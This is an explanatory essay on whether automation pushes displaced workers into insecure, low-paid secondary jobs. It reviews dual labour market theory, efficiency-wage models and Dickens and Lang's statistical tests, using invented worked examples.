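# Does automation push workers into insecure, low-paid jobs without prospects?

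## The claim and its separate parts

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Much of the public argument about it concerns how many jobs will be left, but a second argument, older than current AI systems, is about what kind of jobs they will be. Some economists divide the labour market into primary jobs, which offer stable employment, good pay and a route to promotion, and secondary jobs, which offer low pay, high turnover and little prospect of anything better. If that division is real, automation could do a lot of harm without raising unemployment. A bookkeeper who loses a job to accounting software might find work again within months, but as a cleaner or a security guard, with lower pay and no route to promotion.

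David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds a version of this view. In a podcast interview with Lynn Thoman, *A Smarter, More Hopeful Future of Work*, he said that automation, and to some extent trade, had displaced much of the office and factory work done by people with a middling education. He said these workers were "pushed predominantly downward into low-paid services" such as food service, cleaning and security.

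Several things have to be true for that account to hold, and some could be true while others are false. Office work could disappear without any office worker moving into a worse job, if the older clerks retired and younger people took the cleaning jobs. Workers could move into worse jobs but return to better ones within two years. Or they could move into worse jobs and stay there because a foreign competitor undercut their employer, rather than because of automation.

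### Terms

Economists use "routine" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, and so is much of what bookkeepers and telephone operators used to do. Most adults can drive through city traffic without much thought, but in 2003 this was not a routine task because nobody could write down the rules. Routine work therefore need not be dull, easy or badly paid.

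The definition is also dated, because AI systems that learn from examples do not need anyone to write the rules down first, and they now do some of the work that the 2003 paper treated as work for people. Economists mostly reserve "routine" for tasks that conventional software and machinery can do, and measure separately what AI can do.

Two further terms are easy to confuse. Task displacement happens when machines or software take over tasks that a group of workers used to perform. A displaced worker is someone who lost a job involuntarily because the employer cut the post or closed the workplace. Either can happen without the other. A bank teller whose customers switch to cash machines loses tasks but may well keep the job. A machinist whose plant moves abroad is a displaced worker, even though no machine took over the work.

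The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), the official American count of displaced workers, draws on a household survey that the government has run every second January since 1984. The count covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. Most of the published analysis concerns people who had held the job for at least three years. Automation is not a listed reason. A clerk who lost a job to new software would probably report an abolished position, as would a clerk who lost one in a merger. A worker whose firm closed because a rival automated first would report a closure.

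AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is doing. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, use a common test: could access to a current AI system cut the time a task takes by at least half, at the same quality? A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system can do this alone, 0 if it cannot, and by convention one half if the saving would need extra software, deeper integration with the firm's systems, or the ability to interpret images. The score for an occupation is then a weighted sum over its tasks:

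exposure = Σ (share of working time spent on the task × score of the task)

A hypothetical clerk spends half the week on tasks that score 1, 30 per cent on tasks that score one half, and the rest on tasks that score 0. The clerk's exposure is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0, or 0.65. The score of one half is a choice about how much to count software that nobody has built yet, and data can't settle it. The clerk's exposure would fall to 0.5 if those tasks scored 0 and rise to 0.8 if they scored 1.

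None of these figures is the share of the clerk's job that will disappear. Mouchel and colleagues stress that exposure is not the same as displacement or adoption, and that it does not forecast wages. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, makes the same point. An exposure score assumes that a job's tasks stay as they are today, and it ignores whether automating them would be profitable and whether cheaper output would bring in more customers. A high score therefore does not show that a worker is about to lose a primary job. The choice of index also changes who appears to be at risk. Older indices mostly pointed to low-paid, repetitive work, while newer ones built around AI tend to point to better-paid analytical and administrative jobs.

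The OECD's *Incidence of low and high pay* uses the conventional threshold for low pay, two-thirds of median earnings, and counts only full-time workers. If the median full-time worker earns 900 a week, a full-time worker earning less than 600 is low-paid. A low-paid job is not necessarily a secondary one, since an apprentice may earn little and have excellent prospects. A worker whose pay falls sharply can still earn more than the threshold.

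### Five premises

With those terms in hand, the claim comes apart into five premises.

1. Jobs divide into primary and secondary ones, with a real gap between them.
2. Secondary jobs rarely lead to better ones.
3. Automation removes primary jobs, or the ways into them.
4. The people affected end up in secondary jobs.
5. Automation is the cause, as opposed to trade, recession or government policy.

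Whether jobs divide into a better and a worse kind, and whether people get out of the worse kind, are questions about the labour market that would arise even without further automation. The answers affect how much harm a move down does. If jobs range gradually from good to bad, a worker can still move to a worse one, but no barrier separates it from better jobs. If most people leave low-paid work after a year or two, automation lowers their earnings for that time, which is a serious loss but much smaller than one lasting a whole career.

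Premise 3 combines two claims with an "or". A firm can cut its analysts, or it can keep them all and stop hiring juniors. The second option closes what economists call a port of entry, a junior post through which outsiders join a firm's promotion ladder, without anyone already on the ladder necessarily losing anything. The premise also requires that the automated jobs were primary jobs, and many were not. According to Autor and colleagues, cashiers are among the workers whose calculating and communicating tasks computers took over. A cashier who loses a badly paid job with no prospects and then takes a cleaning job has had a hard few months, but has not moved from the primary to the secondary part of the market.

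People who lose good work may move into worse jobs, but they can also find a similar post at another firm, retrain, retire or stay unemployed. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Autor expects many to move into worse jobs because pay rewards expertise. Once a machine supplies that expertise, the worker has few other skills that earn the old wage, and training for another expert job takes years. The jobs such a person can start straight away are ones most adults can learn quickly, which is why they pay poorly. This reasoning gives grounds to expect a move down, but premise 4 needs evidence of where people actually went.

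Premise 5 matters most in practice, because if recessions push workers into secondary jobs, slowing down automation will not help them. Causes also overlap in time. Autor says in the same interview that nobody really knows how many jobs AI has taken so far, because the whole labour market was slowing down while the technology spread.

Each of the five premises can be true to a greater or lesser degree. A premise may also hold for one group of workers, such as machine operators in the 1980s, but not for another, such as translators now.

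### Three outcomes

People who accept all five premises may still have different events in mind. Laid-off workers may move into worse jobs, new workers may start lower than they would have a generation earlier, or people's existing jobs may get worse. In newspaper articles and quite a few economic arguments, writers switch from one to another without saying so.

Laid-off workers and newcomers differ partly in their ability to adapt. Autor observes in the Issues in Science and Technology interview that changes of occupation usually happen between generations. A translator's child may choose data science, but that doesn't help the translator. In other families, the child may be the one who is worse off. The parent keeps a secure clerical job until retirement, while the child, who would once have followed, finds no opening and goes into food service. Nobody in that family has lost a job, and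 the child is worse off only in comparison with having the clerical job that automation, or something else, eliminated before the child applied.

Jobs that get worse are even harder to see, because workers keep the same employer and job title. Autor's example of lost expertise is the taxi driver, whose specialised knowledge of the streets was once something people paid for. Anyone can now get directions from a phone, so taxi drivers still drive but have many more potential competitors. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) makes the general point that AI will change the value of human expertise as well as which jobs exist.

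Remedies differ too. Autor favours wage insurance, under which the state pays part of the gap between a worker's old wage and new one. He describes a trade-related American scheme in which someone who fell from 25 dollars an hour to 15 would receive another 5 dollars an hour for up to two years, within a cap of 5,000 dollars. That helps laid-off workers, but not newcomers, who have no old wage to insure, or drivers whose earnings shrink in the same job, who have not lost a job.

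### An economy of one hundred workers

A small invented economy shows how the three outcomes look in the statistics. It has 40 routine workers who earn 900 a week, 20 service workers who assist or care for people in person and earn 500, and 40 professionals who earn 1,500. In this example, the routine jobs are primary, the service jobs are secondary, and everyone works full time. Automation then affects ten of the routine jobs.

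In case A the employers cut the ten posts and the ten workers move to service jobs. In case B the ten workers retire as planned, the employers do not replace them, and ten newcomers who might have had those posts go into service work. In case C the software takes over the harder part of the work, and the employers keep the ten workers but cut their pay to 700 and put them on short contracts.

| Measure | Before | Case A | Case B | Case C |
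|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine workers | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Service workers | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Professionals | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Displaced workers | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomers starting in service work | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Workers paid less in the same post | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Share in low pay | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Average weekly pay | 1,060 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,040 |

A census of occupations gives identical figures for cases A and B, with middle-paid occupations shrinking and low-paid ones growing. This is half of what economists call job polarisation, in which high-paid and low-paid occupations grow while those in between shrink. Someone who looked only at these figures might report that ten clerks had become cleaners, which did not happen in case B.

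A survey of displaced workers distinguishes the two cases. It counts ten people in case A and, if it covers pay as the American one does, can record a fall from 900 to 500. It counts nobody in case B, because retiring on schedule is not displacement and the newcomers had no job to lose. Turnover figures also help. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) counts hires, quits and layoffs separately, so it would show ten layoffs in case A and none in case B. But it groups jobs by industry, so it doesn't separate a hospital's cleaners from its surgeons. To measure case B properly, a researcher has to compare the first jobs of successive groups of school and college leavers, or track how many young people are hired into routine occupations.

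Case C does not change the occupation counts, and no one appears in the displacement survey. The low-pay rate also stays at 20 per cent, because 700 is still above the threshold of 600. Average pay falls a little, but that could also happen if lower-paid juniors replaced senior staff. Only records that follow the same people in the same posts, and include their pay, hours and type of contract, show that the job itself got worse.

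The low-pay rate can also mislead in case A. Suppose the ten clerks find only part-time service work. A count limited to full-time workers then leaves them out, and the rate is 20 in 90, or about 22 per cent. That is lower than the 30 per cent when they worked full time, even though the clerks are worse off.

Nothing in the table identifies automation as the cause. If imports had removed the ten posts, every number in case A would be the same. Some statistics do record a stated reason. For example, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026) tallies the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts, including AI. But an employer may prefer to mention new software rather than admit to weak sales, and the announced cuts may not have happened yet.

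Premise 5 requires a comparison with the same economy without the automation. If imports would have removed four of the ten posts anyway, automation accounts for six. Autor and colleagues describe the ideal experiment as two identical economies, both closed to trade, where the price of computing power falls sharply in only one. Nobody can run this experiment, so economists compare industries, regions or firms that automated more with others that automated less, and then argue about how else they differed.

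## What makes a job secondary

The idea of a secondary job came out of American research on urban poverty around 1970. Many Black workers in the inner cities were unemployed at any given time. *Notes for a Theory of Labor Market Stratification* (Piore, 1972) attributes this to the poor quality of the jobs they could find, whereas the earlier diagnosis was that they could not find work. These jobs paid little, offered no prospects and left workers exposed to a supervisor's favouritism and temper. People left or lost them so often that many were between jobs. Primary jobs were above all more stable, and they also came with fair procedures.

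In *Primary and Secondary Labor Markets*, a critical review of this work, Wachter (1974) wrote that its most unusual claim was that the important division is between good and bad jobs, not between skilled and unskilled workers. Dual theorists believed that many people in secondary jobs could do primary jobs with only the usual training, but were kept out by discrimination, other institutional barriers and a shortage of good jobs. They therefore expected training programmes to achieve little and wanted governments to create more good jobs instead.

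The claim matters for automation because it concerns what workers lose when their jobs disappear. If a bookkeeper's salary reflects her abilities, another employer will pay her about as much. But if part of the salary comes with the job, she loses that part when the job disappears and can recover it only by finding another job of the same kind.

### Ladders inside the firm

Most of the theory's primary jobs belong to internal labour markets, which the economists Peter Doeringer and Michael Piore described in a 1971 book, *Internal Labor Markets and Manpower Analysis*. An internal labour market is a factory or other administrative unit where a set of rules determines pay and who gets which job. As *Ports and Ladders* (Osterman and Burton, 2005) summarises it, the firm hires outsiders into certain jobs, called ports of entry, where wages are open to market forces, and fills the posts above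 by promotion. In setting wages for those higher posts, it gives more weight to custom and to what seems fair compared with neighbouring jobs.

A bottling plant might hire labourers from outside, promote some of them to run the filling line and later put a few of those in charge of repairs. Labourers have a going wage because other firms nearby also want them, but there is hardly one for someone who knows the faults of this particular filling line. The plant would struggle to hire such a person from outside, and that person would struggle to sell the knowledge elsewhere.

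Doeringer and Piore also saw an economic use for the ladder. Much training is informal, with an experienced worker showing a newer one what to do. Few people will train someone who might then take their job for less money, but rules that protect senior workers from competition from below remove that worry. The ladder also gives trained workers a good reason to stay, because if they leave they have to start again at the bottom of another firm's ladder.

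Economists disagree about why firms have such systems. Doeringer and Piore emphasized custom and power. Osterman and Burton recount that unions bargained for seniority rights to stop foremen from acting arbitrarily. Wachter thought the same rules were mostly efficient. On this view, attaching pay to jobs avoids repeated bargaining with workers who are hard to replace. Promotion from within lets the firm observe people before giving them more important work, so good workers end up in good jobs.

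Wachter added that the dual theorists had proposed no alternative to efficiency as employers' motive, so they could not predict how firms would respond to a policy. Automation raises the same problem, because if custom sets the rules, it is hard to predict when a firm will abandon them. But if promotion ladders exist to protect training that only one firm can use, the firm should lose interest in them once software makes that training unnecessary.

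The 1971 account dealt with blue-collar work in large and medium-sized firms. Offices were similar but not identical. Osterman and Burton describe a study of one bank's personnel records in which Baker, Gibbs and Holmstrom found clear job ladders and pay sheltered from outside wages, but no well-defined ports of entry (the jobs that firms fill from outside). Researchers had written almost nothing about small firms, although workplaces with fewer than 100 employees accounted for more than half of American jobs in 1997.

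### Piore's two tiers

Primary jobs include both a machine operator's and a hospital consultant's, which have little in common, so Piore split them into two tiers. Lower-tier jobs are steady, repetitive ones in factories and offices, with elaborate work rules. Upper-tier jobs are professional and managerial. They pay better, vary more, and cannot be entered without formal education. Upper-tier workers follow an internalised code of behaviour instead of written rules. They change jobs often, as secondary workers do, but usually to move up.

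High turnover alone is not enough to identify a secondary job. Piore proposed looking at mobility chains, his term for the regular sequences of schools and jobs that people pass through. On a primary chain, jobs lead to others with better pay or higher status. In secondary work the order is more or less random, so people may move from washing dishes to washing cars or the other way round. The same kind of job can be on either sort of chain. A stock boy is on a primary chain if he is learning the stock clerk's work and will probably get that job, but not if the shop hires its clerks from outside.

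A job at the bottom of a career ladder can also stop leading to promotion. Piore thought this had happened to a number of junior posts that employers opened to Black workers in the 1960s. The posts took on the character of secondary jobs, and the firms began to recruit for the ladder one step higher up. A count of jobs would show no loss, because the junior posts still existed.

Piore's argument contradicts the claim that automation destroys primary jobs. He thought most industries could produce in two ways. A firm with steady demand for a standard product can split the work into narrow tasks and buy specialised machinery, which creates production and maintenance jobs that can form a promotion ladder. A firm that cannot predict its orders is reluctant to buy the machines, so it relies on craftsmen or professionals plus unskilled helpers, with very few jobs in between. On this account, mechanisation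 and lower-tier primary jobs grew together. The evidence came from Piore's own studies of firms, including a large maker of paint brushes. It concerned machines that needed operators, and machines that run without them do not create the same promotion ladders.

Other parts of the essay have aged badly. Piore traced the supply of secondary workers to a "lower class subculture" sustained by migration, a hypothesis based on scattered evidence. He also conceded that his scheme described men's careers better than women's. He put low-level clerical jobs in the lower tier because the work was repetitive, but the scheme failed to describe the careers of the women who held many of them. This gap is awkward because much of the work that computers later took over was office work.

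### Segmentation as an employers' strategy

In *Dual Labor Markets*, the radical economists Reich, Gordon and Edwards (1973) accepted the division between primary and secondary jobs but traced it to segmentation, a historical process in which political and economic forces split the labour market into submarkets with different rules. They identified three other divisions: one within primary work, between routine "subordinate" jobs and problem-solving "independent" ones, and two more by race and sex. Minority workers, women and young people held most of the secondary jobs.

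Their history starts around 1890. Factories had replaced many crafts with similar semi-skilled jobs, and workers in similar conditions found it easier to act together. The new giant corporations, facing large strikes, looked for ways to divide them. The steel industry introduced a graded system of jobs soon after the formation of U.S. Steel. Ford made workers' credit and their children's schooling depend on staying with the company. During the steel strike of 1919, employers brought in 30,000 to 40,000 Black strikebreakers within a few weeks. Later, educational credentials helped keep office staff apart from factory workers.

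Reich and colleagues also described how secondary jobs could arise without anyone planning them. Large firms with expensive plant needed steady demand, so they left the seasonal and unpredictable part of production to small subcontractors, whose jobs were as unstable as their orders. This economic half of the argument is easier to accept than the political half, and it fits Piore's observations about demand. Job ladders may well have weakened solidarity among workers, but that does not prove employers built them for that purpose, and unions fought for seniority too. In seven pages, Reich and colleagues could offer only episodes as evidence. They also qualified the word "conscious" in a footnote, saying that employers dealt with immediate problems and copied what worked, without grasping all the consequences.

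### Why competition does not close the gap

*A Theory of Dual Labor Markets with Application to Industrial Policy* (Bulow and Summers, 1986) explains how equally able people can go on earning different wages indefinitely. In the model, secondary jobs are so menial that they need no supervision, while primary workers have to be supervised. Employers may pay primary workers more than the going wage to motivate them, so they may not accept a secondary worker's offer to do the same job for less.

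The reasoning is close to that of Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, where the prospect of unemployment keeps people working. A simple version of the dual model follows the derivation in Acemoglu (2024), in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 6*, with secondary work in the place of unemployment. It uses these quantities:

- w is the primary wage.
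- e is what effort costs the worker, in money.
- q is the rate at which an employer catches and dismisses someone who shirks.
- s is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons.
- r is the interest rate.
- V is the present value of falling back on secondary work, so that rV is the steady income equivalent to it.

Let J be the value of a primary job to someone who makes the effort, and K its value to someone who shirks. In each case the yearly return on having the job equals the income from it minus the expected loss from losing it:

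rJ = w − e − s(J − V)

rK = w − (s + q)(K − V)

A worker who shirks avoids the effort e but raises the rate of losing the job from s to s + q.

The lowest wage that secures effort makes the two choices equally good, so set K = J. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0 = −e + q(J − V), or:

J − V = e/q

A primary job must be worth e/q more than secondary work, because otherwise dismissal would not hurt enough. Next, rearrange the honest worker's equation, writing rJ as rV + r(J − V):

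w = e + rV + (r + s)(J − V)

Replacing J − V with e/q gives the wage:

w = e + rV + (r + s)e/q

The first two terms, compensation for effort and what secondary work would bring in, add up to the lowest pay that would keep the worker in the job. The last term is a wage rent, meaning pay above that minimum, which exists because the employer cannot observe effort perfectly.

With e = 2, rV = 10, r = 0.05, s = 0.15 and q = 0.25, the first two terms add up to 12. The rent is 0.20 × 2 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6, so the wage is 13.6. If the employer then learns to catch shirkers twice as fast, q rises to 0.5, the rent halves to 0.8 and the wage falls to 12.8. The worker makes the same effort in the same job for about 6 per cent less pay, and the job's advantage over secondary work, J − V, falls from 8 to 4. Monitoring technology could have this effect without replacing any workers, if it actually reveals effort.

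However, in Acemoglu's full model employers also choose how many people to hire, and they hire more when better monitoring lowers the cost of motivating workers. There would then be more primary jobs, each with a smaller advantage.

The simplification treats V as fixed, although people in secondary work have some chance of moving up. Suppose secondary work pays 10 and people leave it for primary jobs at a yearly rate of 0.05. Raising q from 0.25 to 0.5 then lowers the required wage from 14 to 13. This drop is larger than with V fixed because easier monitoring also reduces the value of a chance at a primary job.

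The model also leaves out promotion. Everyone earns the same wage from the first day to the last, and s is taken as given, so the formula explains high pay but not the other two marks of a primary job. Acemoglu points out that constant wages are not the best arrangement. An employer could pay less at first and more later to give workers more to lose, but might then dismiss experienced workers on false charges to avoid the higher wages. The seniority and grievance rules of an internal labour market would make such dismissals harder. The formula also ignores differences in ability and union bargaining.

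Two studies from 1991 that Acemoglu describes test the link between pay and monitoring. Krueger compared company-owned fast-food restaurants with franchised ones, assuming that the company-owned restaurants monitor their workers less. These restaurants paid more, and their pay rose more steeply with length of service. Cappelli and Chauvin studied a car maker that paid the same wage at all its plants. Plants in areas with lower outside wages, where the premium was therefore larger, dismissed fewer workers for disciplinary reasons. Both results fit the model but don't prove it. For example, plants that pay well above the local rate may dismiss fewer workers simply because they attract better applicants.

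### Where the law draws the line

In the American theories, firms create the division. *The Dual U.S. Labor Market Uncovered* (Ahn, Hobijn and Şahin, 2022) notes that more recent work has concentrated on Europe because of its labour-market institutions and regulations. In the European version, employment law separates permanent from temporary staff. If dismissing a permanent employee costs a year's wages and letting a temporary contract run out costs nothing, a firm unsure of next year's orders will use temporary staff for the uncertain part of its work. If the law also makes a job permanent after two years, the firm has a reason to replace even a good worker after 23 months. Two people with the same qualifications can therefore do the same work with very different job security.

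The division between temporary and permanent jobs is easy to measure because it is written into contracts, and a parliament can change it. But some temporary contracts are trial periods that lead to permanent posts, so a temporary contract alone does not make a job secondary.

In the wage formula, job protection can lower or raise the necessary wage, depending on its form. Protection against redundancy lowers s. If s falls from 0.15 to 0.05 in the first example, the necessary wage drops from 13.6 to 12.8, because a job that is likely to last is worth more effort to keep. Rules that make it harder to dismiss people who shirk reduce q. If q halves to 0.125 in the same example, the wage rises from 13.6 to 15.2.

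Ahn and colleagues stress that a labour market can be divided without such laws. Citing Bulow and Summers and a 1997 work by Saint-Paul, they note that efficiency wages, hiring frictions and swings in demand can also divide it. The sociologist Arne Kalleberg argued in 2003 that American employers seeking flexibility had divided insiders with standard jobs from outsiders on other arrangements. Changing the law might therefore narrow the gap, or change who is on which side, without removing it.

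### Secondary, low-paid, insecure

Several common descriptions of bad jobs overlap with "secondary" but refer to something narrower.

| Description | What it refers to | A job that fits without being secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Low-paid | Pay below a threshold | Apprentice electrician |
| Low-skilled | Little training needed to start | Labourer in a plant that promotes its labourers |
| Insecure | A high chance of losing the job soon | Football manager |
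| Non-standard | Temporary, agency or self-employed status | Surgeon on a short contract |
| Part-time | Fewer hours than a full working week | Senior accountant working three days a week |

Conversely, a full-time, permanent job in a shop can be secondary if the pay is low, there are no prospects and few people stay. A measure of secondary work based on only one of these descriptions will include some people with good prospects and miss others with none.

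### Four test cases

A primary job is stable, offers a route to promotion, and pays more than the worker could get elsewhere. Many jobs have only one or two of these features.

A cleaner with a permanent post at a town hall has a stable job but perhaps few other advantages. Reich and colleagues distinguished the segments mainly by stability, which favours calling the post primary. But it offers no path to a better job, so it is secondary by Piore's later test. If contract cleaners in the same town earn less, the cleaner also receives a wage rent, which could be lost if the council outsourced the work. The post is best described as a mixed case. A laid-off clerk who takes such a post has probably lost income and a career but kept some security.

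The trainee doctor fails the pay test but is much easier to classify. A port of entry does not have to match other employers' wages. As Wachter explained, the total earnings people can expect, including those after promotion, must be enough to attract them. A trainee on 600 a week who can expect 1,500 as a specialist therefore has a primary job, unlike a kitchen porter on 600 with no such prospect. But if hospitals trained many more juniors than they later employed as specialists, some of those juniors would have low pay and no post to move up to.

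A well-paid freelance programmer has no employer to offer promotion and no guaranteed income beyond the current project. Even so, the work resembles Piore's upper tier, where people advance by changing jobs. Kalleberg argued that the consequences of non-standard work depend on how much control workers have, individually and collectively, over skills and other valued resources. The programmer is in a strong position while clients want a skill that few others have. If demand for that skill falls, the programmer has no notice period or severance pay, and the work can quickly become secondary.

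A unionised warehouse worker does work that most adults could learn in a few days. If the union agreement secures pay above the local rate, protection by seniority and first claim on forklift and supervisor posts, the job is a lower-tier primary one. Jobs moving the same boxes in the warehouse across the road are secondary if an agency supplies the workers by the week at the local rate. A census of occupations puts both groups in one category, so a worker who moves from the first warehouse to the second leaves the primary sector without changing occupation.

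## Whether the labour market is divided in two

The dual theories assume that good and bad jobs form two distinct groups. Their main rival, human capital theory, explains pay as a return on the skills people acquire through schooling and experience. It also predicts that some jobs will be badly paid and unstable, because some workers have few skills, so the existence of bad jobs is consistent with both views. Evidence for the dual view would have to show that pay follows different rules in the two groups, or that people who could do good jobs are unable to get them.

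### Sorting jobs by hand

Researchers in the 1970s often began by scoring jobs on several characteristics. *A Test of Dual Labor Market Theory* (Dickens and Lang, 1984) reports that everyone who did this found that bad characteristics tended to occur together and that the distribution of scores had two peaks. But workers with few skills would probably get both worse pay and worse conditions in an undivided market too.

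Other researchers therefore split occupations or industries into a primary and a secondary group and estimated how much an extra year of schooling or experience added to pay in each. Dual theory predicts that an extra year adds little or nothing in the secondary group. Some studies found roughly that pattern and others did not.

Cain (1975), in *The Challenge of Dual and Radical Theories of the Labor Market*, explained why even the results that favoured a divided market were weak evidence. Osterman had classified occupations by his own judgement of how stable and autonomous the work was. Andrisani had counted as secondary the occupations and industries with median earnings below the 33rd percentile of the labour force. Both boundaries were arbitrary, and selecting a sample for low earnings makes schooling look less valuable than it is.

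An invented example of six workers in a single, undivided market shows why. Three have 10 years of schooling and earn 300, 500 and 700 a week, and three have 14 years and earn 400, 600 and 800. On average, the better-educated workers earn 100 more, or 25 for each extra year. Excluding everyone who earns more than 550 leaves two workers with 10 years of schooling, who average 400, and one with 14 years, who also earns 400. Schooling now appears to add nothing to pay, although no one's wage has changed.

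Sorting whole industries also biases results in the other direction. It counts a restaurant chain's accountants and managers as secondary workers, which blurs any contrast between primary and secondary jobs. Because one bias favours the dual theory and the other hides evidence for it, one would expect mixed results.

Cain's more basic complaint was that hardly anyone had said how separate the two groups must be, or how little movement between them is needed, for the market to count as dual. He guessed that occupations ranked by quality would form a single peak, much as incomes do. *The New Challenges to Orthodox Labor-Market Theory*, an Institute for Research on Poverty newsletter account of his better-known 1976 survey, reports that he thought the dissenters' theories weaker than the orthodox one but wanted more evidence before judging them. He also admitted that orthodox economists had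 no convincing explanation of discrimination, and had neglected the possibility that bad jobs shape people's attitudes to work and so help to keep them in those jobs. Dickens and Lang wrote in a 1992 review, *Labor Market Segmentation Theory*, that the theory faded after the critiques by Wachter and Cain.

### Letting wages sort the workers

Dickens and Lang's way round the problem was to leave each worker's sector undecided and estimate it from the data. They fitted three equations at the same time:

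primary wage: ln W = X·B₁ + e₁

secondary wage: ln W = X·B₂ + e₂

sector: Y = X·G + u, with the worker in the primary sector if Y is above zero

W is the hourly wage. X is the worker's characteristics, such as schooling, experience and race, and B₁ and B₂ are the effects of each characteristic on pay. Because wages are in logarithms, an effect of 0.06 means roughly 6 per cent more pay. The terms e₁, e₂ and u cover everything the researchers cannot observe, so nobody observes Y directly.

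For each worker, the method adds up the two ways in which the observed wage could have come about. Leaving aside correlations between the unseen influences, which Dickens and Lang allowed for, this gives:

likelihood = P(primary) × f₁(W) + P(secondary) × f₂(W)

Here f₁ and f₂ measure how probable that wage is under each wage equation. A computer then searches for the effects that make the whole sample's wages most probable. If a man's characteristics give him a 90 per cent chance of being in the primary sector, but his low wage is 20 times as probable under the secondary equation as under the primary one, that chance falls to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 20), or about 31 per cent.

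The data came from the 1980 round of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American household survey. Dickens and Lang used men who headed households, worked outside government and had put in more than 1,000 hours the year before. Their main sample had 1,696 men, and a larger one of 2,812 included many more non-white workers. These are the main-sample estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

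| Effect on log hourly wage | One equation for everyone | Primary equation | Secondary equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of schooling | 0.059 (0.005) | 0.067 (0.005) | −0.003 (0.072) |
| One more year of experience | 0.010 (0.001) | 0.013 (0.001) | 0.001 (0.002) |
| Being white | 0.134 (0.040) | 0.008 (0.166) | −0.192 (2.73) |

Workers in the primary sector with four more years of schooling earn about 31 per cent more. In the secondary sector, neither schooling nor experience has a detectable effect on pay, and predicted pay is lower than in the primary sector for nearly everyone. Two pay equations fit the data much better than one. A second equation always improves the fit a little, but the test statistic was 177, far above the roughly 29 needed to reject a single market at the 1 per cent level.

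The finding that wages in the secondary sector do not rise with schooling or experience is less certain. The estimated return to experience is precise and very close to zero, but the standard error for schooling is so large that the true return could be zero or as high as in the primary sector. Only about 11 per cent of the men were in the secondary sector, which left little data for these estimates. Still, most men clearly belonged to one sector or the other, as their estimated probabilities of being in the secondary sector clustered below 10 per cent and above 90 per cent.

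### Testing for barriers

Human capital theory could still hold if two kinds of job had different wage equations. If anyone in a job where pay doesn't rise with experience can move to one where it does, the people who stay have presumably chosen to. Dickens and Lang therefore tested whether workers were free to choose between the two kinds of job.

If men are free to choose their sector, a characteristic should affect which sector they work in only through its effect on what they gain by working there. For example, if being white does not widen the gap between primary and secondary pay, white and non-white men with the same schooling and experience should be equally likely to hold primary jobs, unless they differ in how much they mind the drawbacks of secondary work. The larger sample did not fit this pattern. The test statistic for schooling, race and marriage together was 14.9, above the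 9.2 needed to reject the pattern at the 1 per cent level.

The model assigned 27.6 per cent of non-white men and 9.7 per cent of white men to the secondary sector. A simpler version, which held the secondary wage flat, put the shares at about 18 and 11 per cent. In that version, the crowding of non-white men into the secondary sector accounted for more than 40 per cent of the racial pay gap. Dickens and Lang concluded that employers discriminated in filling primary jobs. Differences in taste could explain the uneven split if Black workers disliked secondary jobs less than white workers did, but other research had found that Black workers were less likely to quit, keener on unions and more concerned about safety, which all suggest a preference for primary jobs.

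### Objections to the two equations

The model assumes that the unobserved influences on pay follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. If they do not, two equations might fit better than one only because a mix of two bell curves can approximate many other shapes. The spread of wages might also differ between kinds of worker within a single market. In either case, the secondary sector could be a statistical artefact.

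Dickens and Lang (1987), in *A Goodness of Fit Test of Dual Labor Market Theory*, replied by comparing each model's predicted distribution of wages with the actual one for the 1,696 men. They gave the single-market model one more parameter than their dual model and let its spread of wages vary with schooling, race and experience. With wages grouped in one-dollar bands, the test did not reject the dual model at the 5 per cent level (statistic 28.4), but it clearly rejected the single-market model (67.5).

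With 25-cent bands the dual model also failed the test, apparently because wages cluster at round numbers. Even with the wider bands it missed peaks at 7.50 and 10 dollars an hour. These misses matter little for a theory of segmentation, since employers' preference for round figures has little to do with segmentation. But the test result does depend on the width of the bands, and Dickens and Lang expected their model to fail in any case with a large enough sample. They also had to design the rival single-market model themselves, so they could not rule out that another one would do better.

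This exchange weakened the evidence for barriers. Dickens and Lang conceded that influences that don't follow a normal distribution, or a third sector, could alone have produced the apparent lack of free choice. The case for discrimination in hiring therefore has to rest largely on other evidence.

Dickens and Lang (1985), in *Testing Dual Labor Market Theory*, also used their method to check earlier classifications of workers. In the cases they examined, at least half of the full-time, prime-age men whom earlier researchers had placed in the secondary sector had a high probability of belonging to the primary sector. The studies that had most supported dual theory had misclassified the fewest men by this measure. If Dickens and Lang's model is right, these errors would explain the mixed results of the 1970s. Later research on automation may have a similar problem, because it often treats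 a move into a "service occupation" as a move into a bad job.

### Union members and women

Union jobs are well paid and hard to get, so the primary sector might simply be the unionised one. In *Labor Market Segmentation and the Union Wage Premium*, Dickens and Lang (1986) estimated a separate wage equation for union members and looked for two sectors among the other workers. The sample was 4,392 men from a 1983 survey, all earning more than the minimum wage.

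The results still showed two sectors, but pay in the secondary one now rose with schooling and experience. A year of schooling added 2.6 per cent to pay there and 6 per cent in the non-union primary sector, and the return to early experience was also about half as large in the secondary sector. The gap in pay remained wide. A man with average non-union characteristics could expect 11.47 dollars an hour in a primary job and 6.98 in a secondary one. This looks like a milder division than the original theory proposed, because the worse jobs still reward some skill.

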